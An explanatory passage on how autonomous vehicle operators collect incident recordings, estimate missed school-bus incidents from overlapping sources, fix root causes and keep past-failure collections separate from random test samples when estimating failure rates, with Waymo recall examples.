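A fleet can't keep and label everything its cameras record, so its operator sets triggers that save the minutes around certain events. Common triggers are hard braking, a collision, a request for remote assistance and conflicting readings from two sensors. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also serve as a trigger. Like any selection rule, triggers miss some cases. A car that smoothly passes a school bus may not brake hard or request assistance. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses.

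A second, independent source of reports also lets the operator estimate how many incidents both sources missed. Suppose the triggers find 30 bus incidents, the schools' cameras find 25, and 15 are the same. The triggers caught 15 of the cameras' 25, or 60%, so if they caught 60% of all incidents, the total is about

30 × 25 / 15 = 50

The two sources together found 40 incidents, which leaves an estimated ten or so that neither found. The estimate is based on the overlap between the sources, a method ecologists also use to count fish in a lake. If both sources tend to include the same conspicuous incidents, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, so the operator should also review a random sample of ordinary driving.

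Engineers then replay the recording to find the first thing that went wrong, because the fix depends on it. Adding bus photographs to a detector's training data would not fix the planning fault of August 2025, and retraining the car would not fix a remote assistant's mistake. If the detector missed something, they look for the condition that made the case hard and add it to the list of attributes.

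The conditions that test data misses can be very specific. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's November recalls, which covers officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. An attribute list could have included both "police officer" and "partly hidden" for years without anyone testing what the car does when an officer disappears from view halfway through a manoeuvre.

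A new attribute also means relabelling old data. If annotators labelled closed lanes in earlier recordings as ordinary road with some cones on it, a model trained on both old and new labels learns from contradictory examples. The team has to search the old recordings for the same situation and apply the new definition to the test data too. Otherwise, a corrected detector's right answers will be counted as errors.

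Before anyone trains on the new cases, the team divides them between training and test data by event. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May may have recorded the same cones, so all seven recordings belong in the same set.

In the retest, the new version should handle the original incident, but passing may mean only that developers adjusted the software until it handled that recording. It also needs to handle similar cases that the developers have never seen. To show with 95% confidence that a car drives past fewer than 1 in 100 stopped school buses, the team needs 299 independent encounters without a failure. It can stage or simulate most of them, though these may not resemble real encounters. Finally, the team reruns its general tests, because a change meant to solve one problem can cause another, as Waymo's August release did.

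Waymo's school bus update began reaching cars six days after the company decided to release it. The filing reports that validation was successful, but not how many encounters the validation included or whether engineers had used the same encounters to develop the fix. Both facts would have helped outsiders judge in December how much to expect from the update.

### Why past failures can't estimate a failure rate

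After several years of this, a team has a large collection of situations that its system once handled wrongly. The collection is excellent for checking that old faults don't return. But if the team mixes it into a random test set, the combined score no longer estimates how often the system fails in use.

In this invented example, the old version of a detector misses 1% of pedestrians. A retrained version also misses 1%, but only half of the people it misses are people the old version also missed. The team tests both versions on 10,000 randomly sampled pedestrians and on 500 whom the old version missed on the road.

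| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 10,000 random pedestrians | 100 | 100 |
| Misses among 500 past failures | 500 | 250 |
| Miss rate on the combined set | 5.7% | 3.3% |

The combined set overstates the miss rates of both versions and makes the new version look much better than the old one, although it is no safer. The old version fails on all 500 extra cases because they were collected from its failures. The failures that the new version introduces are missing because nobody has yet driven with it and recorded them.

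Weighting can't correct this, because a pedestrian the old version found had no chance of being among the 500, even if the new version misses that person.

The team should therefore keep the two sets apart. Each new version has to pass the collection of past failures, while the team estimates the failure rate from a random sample of recent operation. Once developers have used that sample to fix faults, they need to draw a new one. One inexpensive way to do this is to run the new version in shadow mode, where it doesn't control the car, and label a random selection of its inputs.

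Organisers of a public benchmark face the same problem when they add field cases. If they add the failures of one company's detector, that company's next model starts at a disadvantage to its competitors. They can publish the additions as a separate test under a new version number and leave the original images unchanged, so that old and new scores remain comparable.
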